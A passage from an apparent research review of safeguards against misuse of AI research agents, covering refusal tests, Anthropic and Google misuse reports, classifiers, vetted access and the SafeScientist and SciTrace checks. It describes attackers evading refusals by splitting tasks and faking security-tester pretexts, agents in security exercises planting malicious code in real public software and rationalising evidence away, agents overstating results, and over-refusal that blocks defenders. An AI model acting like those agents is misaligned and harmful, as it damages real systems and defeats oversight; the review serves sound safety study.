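Tests for malicious software also need both error rates, which Anthropic's paired requests for Claude Code provide, and they should separate the model's refusals from the filter's blocks. The concealed threat is the most useful feature to borrow. A research agent usually starts from existing code, so a user could make an innocent-sounding request and leave the malicious part in the files. A software version of *BioSecBench-Refusal* would mix such tasks with legitimate security work that sounds alarming, which models and filters already reject too often.

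Software would be harder to classify. Weidener and colleagues could check whether an organism was on an official list, but a similar list for software would be hard to maintain because there are so many programs and they are easy to alter. Whether an exploit is malicious also depends on facts outside the code. Experts writing a software test would have to decide what those facts were for each task and how many of them the agent could find out.

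The greatest difference from malicious software is that someone with instructions for making a dangerous biological agent still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices carry out laboratory work relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant benefit overall, although there were signs that the models helped with some steps. So many people in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

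Lack of skill was only part of the reason that language models did not help novices in the lab. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so wrong advice is becoming less of a barrier. Automation may also reduce the need for skill. Weidener and colleagues cite a laboratory directed by GPT-5 that tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins, while people only prepared the ingredients and handled supplies. *ABC-Bench* (2026) lists writing instructions for laboratory robots among the abilities that matter for biosecurity.

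Someone who gets malicious code from an AI agent can try to use it without first doing anything comparable to laboratory work, although the target's defenses may still stop it.

This affects how much a given miss rate matters. If a user who gets help succeeds with probability $s$, the expected number of successes from $n$ dangerous requests is

$$n \cdot M \cdot s$$

With 100 requests and a miss rate of 20 per cent, an agent would help 20 users. The number who then succeed depends on $s$, and the two values used here are invented. If $s$ is 1 per cent, as it might be where laboratory work is needed, the expected number of successes is 0.2. If $s$ is 50 per cent, as it might be with software, the expected number is 10, which is 50 times as many for the same refusals.

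The formula leaves out how much damage each success does. An engineered disease could kill far more people than nearly any computer virus, which is a good reason for companies to accept more over-refusal in biology than in programming. Biology also has safeguards that don't depend on the model. Wintermute and colleagues mention DNA order screening and institutional safety committees. A programmer can run a finished virus without ordering anything or asking a committee.

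## Records of misuse and of malicious code nobody asked for

The companies that run foundation models see some of what attackers do outside red-team tests, and publish part of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers it describes used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos.

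### Malicious software in Anthropic's cases

Five of the cases give an idea of the range.

| Operators | Use of Claude | Requests refused | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Developing and maintaining spying software | Not reported | Data stolen from governments and drone makers, including over 300,000 identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group | Finding unknown security flaws, writing malware | Not reported | About 50 organizations targeted; students' and citizens' data taken |
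| French-speaking activist | Breaking into political organizations, searching the stolen data | Not reported | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Iranian operator | Surveillance malware aimed at Iranians | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | No victims reported |
| Two Iranian security units | Surveillance tools, including a malicious browser extension | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Extension used to collect people's identities from social networks |

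Anthropic cut off the operators in all five cases, but it doesn't say what first drew its attention to them.

Claude's refusals in the case of the lone Iranian operator are the easiest to compare with a test. It refused nine out of ten requests, almost exactly the rate at which several Claude models refused malicious requests in Anthropic's own test of Claude Code. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the operator made. The refusals didn't stop the project. Tang and colleagues had warned that users could divide a harmful aim into smaller pieces, and once the operator did this, Claude refused less consistently and eventually helped build a program for spying on people's computers.

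Claude refused requests from the two security units when the purpose was visible, but complied with many of their requests for the software that served that purpose. The purpose is clear from a request to profile a dissident, but usually not from a request to fix a browser extension.

The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, came closest to running a research agent. In its harness, Claude proposed possible flaws in security products, wrote code to test each idea on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory, and revised the code until it worked. DeepScientist uses the same closed loop for harmless goals. The system ran while its owners were away, and one line of work found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Claude evidently complied with most of the steps, perhaps because legitimate researchers also look for flaws in security products. The group then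 tried to use exploits against the same kinds of product in government organizations.

### Virus research in an ordinary form

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Similar research could lead to better vaccines, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. The combination of the application's content and the planned location, a military research institute, worried Anthropic.

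The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, so the case doesn't show whether Claude would have refused by itself.

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The platform then began to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would reject. It deliberately treated refusals as faults, which the *Hephaestus* design might do by accident. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the developer had presented as a remedy for over-refusal. Claude later helped to edit the chikungunya project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

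A customer of another reseller succeeded in getting Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic points out that the resulting knowledge would be equally useful for keeping a virus dangerous or making it more so.

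Anthropic also observes that an openly malicious request is often a sign of an unsophisticated attacker, because a capable one gives a plausible scientific reason. If so, a test that uses only openly malicious goals, as the DeepScientist virus test may have done, measures the defense against the people least able to do damage.

### Attackers who posed as testers or students

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of users claiming a false professional purpose. It reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators said they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Claude complied and carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

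Monitoring caught the group in mid-September because the activity went on for so long. By then it had broken into a few of its targets and taken data. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The attackers' main technical difficulty was that Claude overstated its results, a problem honest users of research agents will recognize. It sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

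The users combined both kinds of research framing by lying about their purpose and then using a harness to split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. We therefore can't tell how well the lie would have worked without the harness.

Google has found people using the same approach to misuse Gemini. Some posed as security researchers, and others as students in a hacking competition, to get information that Gemini would otherwise have blocked. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, an attacker linked to China got help this way and kept using the pretext after it worked. An Iranian group seeking help with custom malware claimed to be university students working on final projects or papers. Google responded by disabling assets connected with the attackers and strengthening both its classifiers and the model. The harm is hard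 to trace because a company can rarely track what people do with the advice they get.

A research agent would find nothing odd in a student's security project, which is the kind of work it is for.

Defenders can stop an attack even when a model hasn't refused to help with it. Google reports in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The company believes an attacker developed the exploit with AI and meant to use it on a wide scale. Finding it may have prevented the attack. Defenders can look for malicious code this way regardless of which model wrote it or whether that model had any safety training.

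### What published cases leave out

These records establish that misuse happens, and sometimes which safeguard stopped it. They are a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

Anthropic (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools, a category that includes malware. This share covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic can also ban an account that never obtained a working program.

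Detection and publication can each distort the picture, and in opposite directions. Suppose that 1,000 people try to get malware from a model and 200 succeed. A refused request is easy to notice, while a successful disguise looks like ordinary work, so suppose the company detects 60 per cent of the failures and 10 per cent of the successes. Its files then contain 480 failures and 20 successes, a success rate of

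$$\frac{20}{480 + 20} = 4\%$$

when the true rate is 20 per cent. If the company goes on to publish the ten most alarming cases, all of them successes, its readers see a rate of 100 per cent. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic says outright that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Publicity matters too, as it does when developers test their own agents. A company looks good when it catches spies, but not when it misses them for months.

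Each company can also see only how its own models are used. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the state's intelligence service. The finished system ran on a local model, so banning the consultant's account had no effect on it. Someone who used a local model from the start would not appear in a company's records.

### Malicious code as a means to an authorized task

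In the cases so far, a person chose the target or the aim. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent had been trying to plant malicious code in a real, public software project without being asked.

The agent had been assigned a legitimate task, which was to solve a security exercise on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the public project would give it control of a system in the exercise. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code was malicious. The agent argued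 with him in public so persistently that he began to doubt his judgment, but he ran the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures cannot be used to estimate a general rate, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind.

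The conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cybersecurity classifiers. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

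A similar case did cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of an error it did. It published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. The classifiers were off, but the model had its usual safety training. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

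Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on the faulty setup. Anthropic (2026) later called the behavior misaligned, because the model had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A refusal test would not have caught this. Mythos 5 refused about nine in ten malicious requests in Claude Code, but it should help attack a practice target, so a tester would have marked its agreement to start as correct. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. The agent came up with the malicious package on its own to get past an obstacle, so there was no user request for it that the model could have refused.

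Testing for this requires a permitted task that the agent can't finish within the rules. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The three models' refusal rates in Claude Code did not reflect this difference. The new figures are also uncertain, because in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

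The two incidents don't fully confirm the warning by Lu and colleagues about unintended malware, because both agents had been told to attack something, even if only a practice target. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. An agent trying to detect machine-written text has little use for malicious code, but one testing a virus detector has to handle it anyway. If that agent worked in DeepScientist's harness, it would also have internet access and a score to improve.

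## Safety training alone or further safeguards

A team that builds a research agent gets the foundation model's safety training along with the model, without having to write a policy, label examples or run a second model. A small university group could hardly teach a leading model to refuse virus research, but it can rent one that already does. Further checks take time and money. In *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), adding two checks to a research agent made each run take 37 to 44 per cent longer.

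Safety training can also act at every stage, because the harness keeps returning to the model. Suppose that a harmful project takes ten calls and the model has a 20 per cent chance of refusing each one. If the calls are independent and a single refusal ends the project, the chance of stopping it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A screen that reads only the incoming goal has only one chance to catch a malicious request. But the calculation assumes that the harness stops when the model refuses. DeepScientist stopped in the virus test, but coding agents often refuse at first and then comply later in the task. The calls aren't independent either, since a model that accepts a goal will probably accept the steps that follow from it.

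Classifiers can also cover a whole project. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. A classifier could therefore block a research agent halfway through a literature search.

Finally, a team that switches to a newer model gets its safety training without extra work, but a small team can't control whether the new model will refuse malicious requests more or less reliably. GPT-6-Luna's refusals held up in harnesses that badly weakened those of GPT-5.2. However, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious coding requests less often than the other Claude models in its comparison.

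These are good reasons to build an agent on a model with safety training. They justify relying on safety training alone only if the model behaves in the agent as it did in its developer's tests and the user does not replace it with another model.

### Whether a model's results carry over to an agent

Ding and colleagues argue that safety claims about a model are "not valid evidence about the deployed research system", and that the deployed system itself has to be tested. As evidence, they cite a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which agents that operated a web browser attempted harmful acts that the same models had refused in chat.

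One study of browser agents is weak evidence for such a general rule. The chemistry comparison from October 2026 supports a weaker version, since some harnesses barely changed a model's response to direct requests while others made it much worse. A model's results are some evidence about an agent, but nobody can tell how much without testing the agent, and the agent's own results are then more useful. The practical advice from Ding and colleagues is therefore still sound, although they word it too strongly.

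DeepScientist's developers tested the whole agent, so the objection doesn't apply to the version they tested, but it applies to version 1.6.0, which offers a choice of coding agents and models that the virus test didn't cover.

Ding and colleagues also describe a 2026 audit by DeLeeuw of how several models handled requests close to biosecurity. Refusals depended more on whether a subject was illegal or notorious than on how dangerous it was, and some changed with the format or the permitted length of the answer. Computer viruses are among the most notorious harmful programs, so the models in the DeepScientist test may have refused the virus more reliably than an equally harmful program that few people have heard of.

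### Replacing the model

A user whose agent refuses can switch it to another model. They could use an open-weight model altered to remove its refusals, but they may not need to. The researcher behind bede.im found that unmodified open-weight models consistently answered biology questions. In the site's comparison, one of DeepSeek's models produced a complete report in three and a half minutes for five cents, about twice the cost of Claude Opus 5.5's refusal.

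Removing refusals takes more effort than picking a different model from a menu. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares how hard it is to change different controls on a model. The paper is about censorship, but the comparison also applies to misuse. Undoing or redoing a model's later training requires its parameters and moderate to high computing power and expertise. However, only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the result.

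Safety training in closed models still gives some protection, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones and an attacker who switches to them loses some ability. That protection is weakest for tasks that don't need the very best model. In the biology comparison, the two top-scoring reports came from open-weight models. Writing a report on a laboratory method is much easier than making a discovery, but much harmful work is also easy.

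Safety training can't stop a determined user who is free to choose the model, but neither can a company's classifiers and identity checks, because the user can avoid all of them by switching to a model from outside the company. Open-weight substitution is therefore a reason to have defenses outside the agent altogether. It isn't a reason to prefer classifiers to safety training, and it doesn't make either useless against people who accept what the agent offers by default.

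### Harmless-looking subtasks

Research agents divide projects into steps, and a model given only one step may have no sign of the project's purpose. Better training can't fully solve this, because the same step is harmless in most projects that include it. A model that refused every request to copy files or open a network connection would be useless for programming.

The harness holds the original goal, the plan and a record of earlier steps, so it can pass this missing context to the model that does the work. It can also give a separate checker the whole sequence of steps. Either approach costs little compared with training a new model, and both help when the agent itself has divided the task.

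These safeguards don't help when the user divides the work before the agent sees it. If someone submits five innocent projects and joins the results by hand, no single run reveals the harmful purpose. A company that hosts the model may still notice the pattern across runs. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. No one can compare the runs this way if they take place on a private computer or are split among five companies.

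### Side effects of heavier refusal training

More safety training could stop more malicious requests, but it can also make models refuse people who defend computer systems. Attackers can avoid this problem by using models without refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, even when the context was defensive. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyze malware.

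The defenders who explained that they had permission received more refusals. Other models have made the opposite mistake. Claude, for example, believed attackers who posed as security testers. In both cases the model couldn't check the user's claim, and more training won't enable it to.

Defensive training can also damage an agent's ability to work. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares agents before and after their models had extra training to withstand attacks. The agents completed between 50.5 and 86.6 per cent of their tasks before the training and between 1.0 and 80.4 per cent after it. Many failed at the first step, before they had seen any output from a tool. The training also failed to make the models secure, as they still let 62 to 73 per cent of attacks through.

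These results are alarming but only loosely related to whether agents refuse harmful goals. The attacks included attempts to override an agent's instructions, and a model can learn to ignore such attempts without learning to refuse requests for a virus. Leading commercial models have had years of refusal training and still finish tasks that take people days. The results are better read as a warning to small teams that might add their own defensive training.

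A more speculative objection comes from simeon_c (2026), in the LessWrong post *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad...” Incident*. The post argues that refusals strong enough to survive persistent attack must embed deep values in a model, and that these values could lead it to act against an honest user near a forbidden subject. The author thinks this happened in an incident with a cofounder's agents, and would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, both trained safeguards and filters. For biology, the author would keep the classifiers but drop the trained refusals.

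The post proposes measurements but reports none. One proposal is to give models a series of tasks that come gradually closer to cybersecurity and see whether misbehavior increases. This would be worth doing if researchers kept the type of task constant. Several of the worst recent incidents happened in security exercises, but the agents in those exercises had orders to attack something, which is a simpler explanation than too much refusal training.

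Another, less convincing proposal is to remove the trained cybersecurity safeguards if closed models turn out to be behind more than half of recent critical incidents. That share would leave out the attacks the safeguards had prevented. Even if they stopped nine attacks in ten, closed models could still account for most of the attacks that remained.

### SafeScientist's four checks

Zhu and colleagues put their further safeguards in the harness. In SafeScientist, agents playing different experts discuss the user's request and develop an idea. The system then gathers information, uses scientific tools and writes a paper. Each stage has its own check.

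Two models screen the request. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier, classifies it by meaning. SafeChecker, the team's own screen, checks it for known ways of disguising a harmful request and for 17 categories of risk. SafeChecker can pass the request, reject it, or attach a warning if the research is risky but worth pursuing. If either model rejects the request, the system stops.

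The results of this stage show how little a second layer may add. On plainly worded risky tasks, Llama Guard missed 20.8 per cent and SafeChecker missed 15.8 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same task only

$$0.208 \times 0.158 \approx 3.3\%$$

of the time. In fact the combined screen missed 13.3 per cent, four times as many, so the two models mostly overlooked the same tasks. The combination was still far better than GPT-4o without help. Averaged over the plain wording and seven disguised ones, it rejected 78.7 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4o rejected 30.1 per cent.

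Another agent monitors the discussion and points out ethical problems. This had little effect while the experts were still discussing ideas. On a five-point scale, the average safety score of ideas rose from 2.31 to 2.54 in biology and didn't change in medicine. When the monitoring agent worked with the agent that summarizes the discussion into a final idea, the score rose to about 4 in every field. These values are weak evidence because a caption in the May 2025 preprint describes them as placeholders.

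The third check compares each use of a tool with that tool's operating rules. The tools are simulated laboratory instruments with settings, such as temperature, that are dangerous at certain values. When another agent gave malicious instructions, the check raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8 to 47.5 per cent. With an honest user, the share rose from 43.3 to 50 per cent, so half the calls were still unsafe.

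Before the paper is published, an ethics reviewer compares it with the standards of major conferences, and the system revises the draft. The revised papers scored 44.4 per cent higher for ethics. This review could keep dangerous instructions out of a published paper, but it comes too late to prevent the creation of malicious software, because the program already exists by the time the paper is written.

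### The benchmark and the 35 per cent gain

The team built a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, and tested SafeScientist on it. The 240 research tasks cover six fields and four kinds of risk, with ten tasks for each combination. Sixty tasks are openly malicious, 60 have a hidden harmful intent, and the other 120 are risky but have no ill intent. The team used AI research tools to find candidate tasks, and human experts checked that the facts were right and the risk was real. A separate set of 120 tasks tests the safe use of 30 scientific tools.

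Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improved safety by about 35 per cent over earlier research agents. That figure comes from 20 of the 240 tasks, all in biology. The AI Scientist and another agent, Agent Laboratory, both scored 2.45 out of 5 for safety, and SafeScientist without its request screen scored 3.30:

$$\frac{3.30 - 2.45}{2.45} \approx 35\%$$

The comparison covered only the literature review and the writing, not the experiments. It therefore measures how safe the papers were, and gives little evidence of what an agent might do while running code.

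With SafeChecker switched on, the score rose to 4.83, which looks close to perfect. But SafeChecker rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and every rejection earned an automatic 5. If $a$ is the average score of the two tasks that it accepted, then

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times a = 4.83$$

and $a$ is 3.3, the same as without the screen. The entire improvement came from refusing to do the work. A system that rejected everything would have scored 5.

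Rejection is a good result for a task that conceals malice. But half of the benchmark's tasks involve no ill intent, and a careful scientist would often go ahead with those, taking precautions. SafeChecker's warning label was meant for such cases. The comparison gives only one average for all 20 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the system detected concealed intent or rejected nearly everything. SciSafetyBench contains no ordinary, low-risk research tasks, which would help distinguish these two possibilities.

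GPT-4o both ran SafeScientist and scored its safety. If it missed a danger while doing the research, it might well miss the same danger as a judge. The team also wrote similar instructions for the judge and the ethics reviewer, so SafeScientist revised its papers to meet criteria close to those used to score it. The gain may be real, but it needs to be tested with an independent judge. The peer-reviewed version that Zhu and colleagues presented in November 2025 repeats the 35 per cent figure in its abstract.

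### SciTrace and sequences of actions

Swaminathan and colleagues built SciTrace on top of SafeScientist in June 2026 to fix two weaknesses. In SafeScientist, findings from one check aren't passed to the others, so a warning about the idea may never reach the agent that runs the experiment. Its tool monitor also examines one action at a time, so it can't detect when harmless actions become dangerous in combination.

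SciTrace keeps a running record of risk and passes it from stage to stage. It rates risk on five levels, from safe to blocked. The overall rating is the highest level so far, raised by another step when certain kinds of risk occur together. Before each use of a tool, a second component checks the proposed action along with all the earlier ones. It can allow, change or block the action, and when it intervenes it suggests a safer alternative. In one biology task, SafeScientist's monitor approved all three steps, while SciTrace blocked the third and directed the agent to a harmless organism so the research could continue.

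To measure the benefit, the team collected 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every action but GPT-4o judged the full sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them, or 78.8 per cent. This is direct evidence that a monitor checking one action at a time can miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking steps, and that a harness can catch much of what the monitor misses.

SciTrace did worst in information science, the field closest to malicious software, where it caught 9 of 14 unsafe sequences. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest this is because they designed the checker around making physical substances, while the dangers in this field often involve leaking data. Fourteen cases are too few to be sure the difference is real, but a team worried about malware would still have to adapt the checker before relying on it.

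Across four foundation models, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points over SafeScientist. Most of the gain came from the check on sequences. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, that check alone raised the share from 78.1 to 89.7 per cent. Passing warnings along alone raised it only to 79.2 per cent, and the two together raised it to 92.5 per cent.

Running on GPT-4o, SafeScientist made 81.2 per cent of its tool calls safely in this study's baseline test, but no more than 50 per cent in the original study by Zhu and colleagues. It also did much worse against disguised requests than they had reported. The two teams may have set up the tests differently. Until someone explains these differences, the ranking of the two systems is more trustworthy than the exact size of the improvement.

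GPT-4o was again the judge. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry and about 0.62 in physics and materials science. SciTrace rejected between 92 and 95 per cent of the risky research tasks. The benchmark includes no ordinary research, so we can't tell how often the system would interrupt an honest scientist.

SciTrace's checks run on the same foundation model as the agent they supervise. They give the model more context and a specific question to answer, which evidently helps, but they still rely on its judgment. If a user replaces the model with one that no longer refuses harmful requests, the checks will run on that model too.

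### The GovAI review's five practices

These systems use only a small share of the available safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published in August 2026, identifies five current practices at three levels. It covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks as well as cyberattacks.

Two of the practices change the model itself. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data a model first learns from, or they can shape its behavior in later training. The refusals in the DeepScientist virus test probably came from this later training. At deployment, developers can monitor a system's inputs and outputs and control who has access to it. Classifiers are a form of monitoring, as are the checks in SafeScientist and SciTrace, although the developer of the harness runs those checks, not the developer of the model. DeepScientist's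 early limit of 30 invited users was access control. The fifth practice, evaluation before deployment, belongs to governance because its results inform the decision on whether to release a system and under what conditions.

A team that relies on the foundation model's safety training is using one of the five practices, or two if the model's developer also filtered the training data. A small team can't filter the data of a model that somebody else trained, but it can evaluate its own agent, screen goals and control access without the resources of a large company.

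Filtering training data aims to keep a model from learning certain things, whereas refusal training teaches it to withhold what it knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes evidence that careful selection of training data can build in strong safeguards, but warns that experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error. Filtering is further limited for malicious software because a virus mostly uses ordinary programming techniques, which a model needs for any computational research.

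Safety evaluations are supposed to guide decisions about release and access, as they did with OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI delayed the model after safety testing found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, the company decided to restrict those abilities to some users, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026).

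It is less clear how well these safeguards work in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls technical safeguards useful but imperfect, and finds limited evidence of their effectiveness across the many real uses of AI. It adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Monitoring has a particular difficulty when the agent itself misbehaves. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which monitors became less reliable when the agent knew about them, and giving the monitor extra information didn't make up for the loss.

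### Classifiers and their false alarms

Fable 5's launch in June 2026 produced some of the best public evidence for classifiers. Outside testers paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around them, meaning one that would let a user work as if the safeguards weren't there, and found none. Another outside tester sent single harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known methods of bypassing refusals, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

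Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal bypass of its classifiers is probably impossible, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. The company aims to make such bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company trained a new classifier to block a partial bypass after somebody reported it. The bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which the old classifier had been blocking out of caution. A company can retrain a classifier much faster than a foundation model, which gives classifiers a large advantage over safety training.

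Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Because malicious users are rare, nearly all of those interventions would affect innocent users. For example, if one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch every malicious session and intervene in 4 per cent of sessions overall, then 399 of the 400 interventions in every 10,000 sessions would affect innocent users. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but any similar figure would give a similar result.

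The interruptions also mostly affect a few professions. At first, Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still went to Opus 5, and that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic tells cybersecurity users to expect frequent switches to another model. It bills customers for some blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks, but only in the categories with the fewest false alarms. These include biology but not cybersecurity, so security researchers presumably get more false alarms.

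For an agent, the harness determines what happens next. In Anthropic's own products, a less capable Claude model normally takes over. In programs that connect to Fable 5 directly, the response stops unless the developer has set up a replacement model. A cautious developer would have the harness end the project at that point and tell the user why.

Simpler filters aren't an easy way to avoid these problems. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defenses on safe requests and finds that those based on fixed rules were the most likely to refuse them. The same defense could also behave very differently with different models, so a small team that copies one from a paper has to measure false alarms with its own model.

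### Vetted access for security and biology

A request for an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a thief or from the software's owner, so neither refusals nor classifiers can tell them apart. Vetted access addresses this by having the company check each user's identity and employer before giving them a less restricted model.

OpenAI has moved furthest in this direction. Its *Trusted access for cyber* explains that the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers for suspicious activity. The company acknowledges that these measures may hinder legitimate security work and invites researchers who need a more permissive model to apply. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users and planned to extend the program to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified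 users* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, when many defenders were reporting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

Anthropic lets vetted users access Mythos instead of Fable, and security professionals whose defensive work is blocked on the Opus models can apply to its Cyber Verification Program.

Biologists have had to wait longer for Anthropic's strongest models. In June the company promised to give a small number of researchers access to Fable 5 without its biology safeguards, and in August it still described this access as a commitment. OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. In May, OpenAI announced access for vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*), and in October it extended sponsored access to eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research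 labs*).

Like refusals, vetting can go wrong in two ways. It can admit someone who later misuses the model, and it can turn away an honest researcher who lacks the right employer or lives in the wrong country. Students with good ideas are likely to be among those turned away. Approved users can also pass their access on, as the platform with an Anthropic account did when it supplied Claude to scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Vetting therefore works best together with monitoring, and OpenAI's vetted users remain subject to its usage policies.

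Vetting users is harder with a research agent because the model's developer may know only the agent's operator. If a laboratory with vetted access puts its agent on a public website, every visitor gets that access without being vetted. The operator would have to vet its own users or connect the public version to a more restricted model.

### Running the agent privately

"Private" can mean two things for a research agent, and the difference matters more than any detail of the harness. Someone can run the harness on a private computer but connect it to a company's model, as many DeepScientist users do when they choose Claude Code or Codex. Or they can download an open-weight model and run both on their own machines.

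| Safeguard | Private harness, company's model | Private harness and private model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains | Remains, but the agent can look things up |
| Safety training | Remains | Remains until the user alters or replaces the model |
| Company's classifiers and monitoring | Remain | Gone |
| Vetted access | Remains | Gone |
| Checks in the harness | User can remove them | User can remove them |
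| Evaluation before release | Company can still restrict the model | Too late to recall the model |

In the first arrangement, every request goes to the company, so a local copy of SafeScientist with all four of its checks removed could still be subject to Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks.

In the second arrangement, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the model. Filtering the training data lasts longest, because restoring the missing knowledge takes effort and expertise. However, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* notes that somebody can supply the missing information along with the request. A research agent routinely finds such information itself when it searches the literature. Filtering might therefore be less effective for an agent than for a chatbot without internet access, at least for information that has already been published.

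A downloaded model also keeps its safety training, which will stop a user who neither alters the model nor looks for another. A license such as the one DeepScientist's developers first planned still formally applies after the download, and might deter a university. Evaluation has to come before release, because a developer who discovers a danger afterwards can't take back the copies already downloaded.

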